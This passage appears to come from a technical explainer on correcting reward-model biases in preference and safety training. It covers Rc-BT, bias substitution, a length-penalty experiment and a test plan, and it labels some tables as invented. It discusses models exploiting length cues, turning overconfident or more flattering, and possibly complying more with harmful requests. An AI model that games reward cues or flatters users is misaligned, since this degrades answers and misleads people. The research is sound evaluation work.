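loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen) ) − λ log σ( r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected) )

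Here x₁ is the prompt whose limit the answer breaks, and x₂ is the prompt whose limit it satisfies. Developers train on these comparisons together with the original pairs. The DPO version uses the joint probability of the prompt and answer because the prompt is now the part that varies.

To test quality separately from length, the team used pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better answer was longer in half and shorter in the other half. A Llama-3.1-8B reward model scored 55.6% with ordinary training, 60.9% with *ODIN* and 72.4% with Rc-BT. Rc-BT needed both kinds of comparison, because with only one, accuracy was at or below that of ordinary training in nearly every case.

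The method roughly doubles the number of pairs, but building them requires no outside language model, according to slides by Cai and colleagues for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. It assumes that a model that learns to treat length as an instruction will stop using length as a hidden cue. The developer must also be able to state the attribute as an instruction and automatically check whether a response follows it. "Don't apologize" would qualify, but "be specific" would be much harder to check.

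Half of the new comparisons reward a *rejected* answer for meeting a stated limit, and in safety data that answer may be harmful. Nobody seems to have tested this risk, so the developer should check whether the trained model is more likely to answer a harmful request when the request includes a word limit.

### When a correction is better than new data

Correcting the reward for an attribute makes sense when the developer can measure the attribute easily, it adds nothing to quality, and it appears in some safe answers and some unsafe ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five attributes that a short program can compute: the numbers of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. Stock apologies would fit the same approach.

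New data is better than a correction when the dataset lacks overlap. If every safe answer is terse and every harmful one is detailed, subtracting the effect of detail would also subtract the effect of harm. New data is also better for attributes that make an answer more useful, such as specificity. A correction addresses only the attributes on the developer's list, whereas varied pairs and ties can also reduce the effect of unlisted ones.

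### Bias substitution

Even a correction that works as designed can make the chatbot worse. Lamparth and colleagues analyze this problem for corrections that target one attribute at a time.

They begin with a list of measurable features of an answer, φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, confidence and flattery. On a fixed set of test answers, they find the weights g that best predict the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Writing Φ for the column of features and E for the average over the test answers, the weights are

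g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

The standard correction is a projection that removes feature i:

corrected reward = r − g_i φ_i

On the test answers, the corrected reward gives feature i a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so any check of that feature's weight will pass. But the chatbot trained on the corrected reward writes different answers from those in the test set. The features are linked differently in that chatbot, and reducing one can change the others.

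Lamparth and colleagues therefore classify outcomes by comparing a chatbot trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any *other* nuisance attribute changed.

| True quality | Other nuisance attributes unchanged | Another nuisance attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | successful mitigation | contaminated success |
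| Stays the same | no practical effect | neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful bias substitution |

There is one more category, audit-distribution sensitivity, for corrections whose outcome depends on which test set the developer used to estimate the weights.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for ranking accuracy, win rates and any combination of such scores, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

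The proof keeps the test set, reward and correction the same and varies only the starting model. A simplified case from the paper's appendix shows how this works. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each with a weight of one, and the correction removes length. If the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution and the penalty β is one, then

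- change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence)
- change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality)

Both correlations are those in the starting model's own answers. The numbers below are invented.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | contaminated success |
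| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's longer answers are less confident, perhaps because hedging takes words, but they are also better. Removing the reward for length makes answers shorter, more confident and worse. Each test-set score is the same in all four rows because the test set has not changed.

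The theorem proves that this can happen, but not how often. It also relies on test answers that come from somewhere other than the starting model. With enough answers from the starting model, a developer could in principle reweight them to predict the effect of training. After heavy training, though, few of those answers would resemble the trained model's.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, so the chatbot moves further from where it started. Corrections usually change the scale, and developers should report by how much.

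A second theorem shows that the developer can identify the outcome by also examining the answers of both trained chatbots and measuring true quality and every nuisance attribute on the list. An attribute missing from the list can still change unnoticed.

### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

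| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | unchanged | unchanged |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-question accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The rate at which the model gave in to users did not change significantly.

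The 15-point drop in accuracy is much more serious than the four-point rise in confidence. The experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts, which would be closer to overcorrection. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model.

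The researchers also retested two published corrections on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of several answers. Post-hoc calibration cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts. But among answers to the *same* prompt, four of the five models favored shorter answers after calibration, and three of those four had a larger length bias than before. Accuracy on math problems fell by 3.6 points with one model. The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, is partly the same researchers' work and improved quality with four of the five models.

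Length may also be linked to flattery. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and prompt. A correction that shortens answers could therefore make a model more flattering, although it didn't do so measurably in the Llama experiment.

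Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference training. In five, including the two they retested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better quality from the trained chatbot but didn't measure enough other attributes to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the correction changed the chatbot's true quality. None of the 30 reported enough evidence to certify success, though some may have succeeded.

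### A test plan for safety training

Safety training needs the same kind of test, whether the developer corrected the reward or rebuilt the pairs. The plan below adds a comparison of training sets, so that the developer can trace a loss of quality to the pairs.

**1. The test set should cross safety with each nuisance attribute.** For length, it should include held-out pairs in which the safer answer is shorter and others in which it is longer. Apology, hedging, layout and specificity need the same split, and one pair can serve several attributes. With 250 pairs in a group and an accuracy of 90%, sampling error is about 4 points either way. The set should also include pairs of equally safe answers in which the more useful one should win. Comparisons should stay within the same prompt, since pooled correlations can hide a bias. For a DPO model, its DPO rewards provide the ranking.

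**2. Training on matched and unmatched sets of equal size.** Both training runs should use the same prompts, starting model and settings. If matching removed some pairs, the same number should be removed at random from the unmatched set, keeping the mix of topics the same. The comparison should use equally safe versions of the two models. If possible, it should be repeated with a starting model from a different family, because the outcome can depend on the starting model.

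**3. Evaluators should measure quality on harmless prompts unrelated to risky topics**, such as requests about recipes, spreadsheets or rental contracts. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous measure over-refusal instead. People should compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the tests should include open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones.

The analysis can separate style from content. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on French chatbot answers, adds style differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

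P(A wins) = σ( θ_A − θ_B + Σ γ_k [f_k(A) − f_k(B)] )

Here θ is a model's rating, f_k is a style feature such as length, and γ_k is that feature's effect on votes. Developers should report ratings with and without the style terms. If a model's answers are worse because they are too short, controlling for length will hide the loss the test is meant to find.

**4. Inspect the trained model's own answers.** At a minimum, measure four attributes:

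- **Length:** the number of words or tokens.
- **Confidence:** how sure the model says it is, and whether it is surer when it is right.
- **Specificity:** the share of points on a checklist that the answer covers. People should write the checklist for each prompt before seeing any answers.
- **Sycophancy:** how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

**5. Use several seeds.** Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs. With five seeds for each dataset, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gap of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. Checking many attributes also produces more false alarms, so it is worth doing a second set of runs to confirm a surprising change.

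### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each training run used 10,000 pairs, and the figures are averages over five seeds. Differences of less than 3 percentage points could be due to chance.

| Measure | Starting model | Unmatched pairs | Unmatched pairs, length corrected | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Test pairs ranked correctly* | | | | |
| Safer answer is shorter | – | 97% | 92% | 93% |
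| Safer answer is longer | – | 66% | 91% | 92% |
| *Harmful prompts* | | | | |
| Safe answers | 61% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Requests fully met | 36% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| *Harmless prompts far from any risk* | | | | |
| Average length | 210 words | 120 words | 205 words | 200 words |
| Checklist points covered | 80% | 66% | 67% | 79% |
| Open questions answered correctly | 58% | 52% | 51% | 58% |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 64% | 64% | 64% | 63% |
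| Average stated confidence | 75% | 76% | 87% | 75% |

The checklist scores indicate that the trade-off between safety and answer quality is learned. After training on unmatched pairs, the model covers 14 points less of what a good answer to a harmless question needs. The model trained on matched pairs is just as safe and loses almost no coverage, so safety doesn't require the loss. The unmatched model also ranks test pairs much less accurately when the safer answer is longer, which may explain the loss. Multiple-choice accuracy does not reveal the problem.

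The share of harmful requests that the model fully met also fell, from 36% to 4%. Safety training is meant to reduce this share, and the share fell equally with matched and unmatched pairs, so the drop is not a learned trade-off.

With the length correction, the model is nearly as accurate on the test pairs as the matched model, and its ordinary answers return to their normal length. But those answers cover no more of the checklist than the uncorrected model's, so the extra words are mostly padding. Stated confidence has also risen by 11 points. This is neutral bias substitution, because quality is unchanged while another nuisance attribute, confidence, has shifted.

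Real results may be less clear. If the matched and unmatched models both lost 14 points on the checklist, the pairs might still share a nuisance attribute that nobody matched, or preference training might have lowered quality, as it did in some image models. To find out which, the developer could train the same starting model on 10,000 matched pairs that have nothing to do with safety. A similar loss would suggest that the training method was the cause, while no loss would be a reason to audit the safety pairs again.
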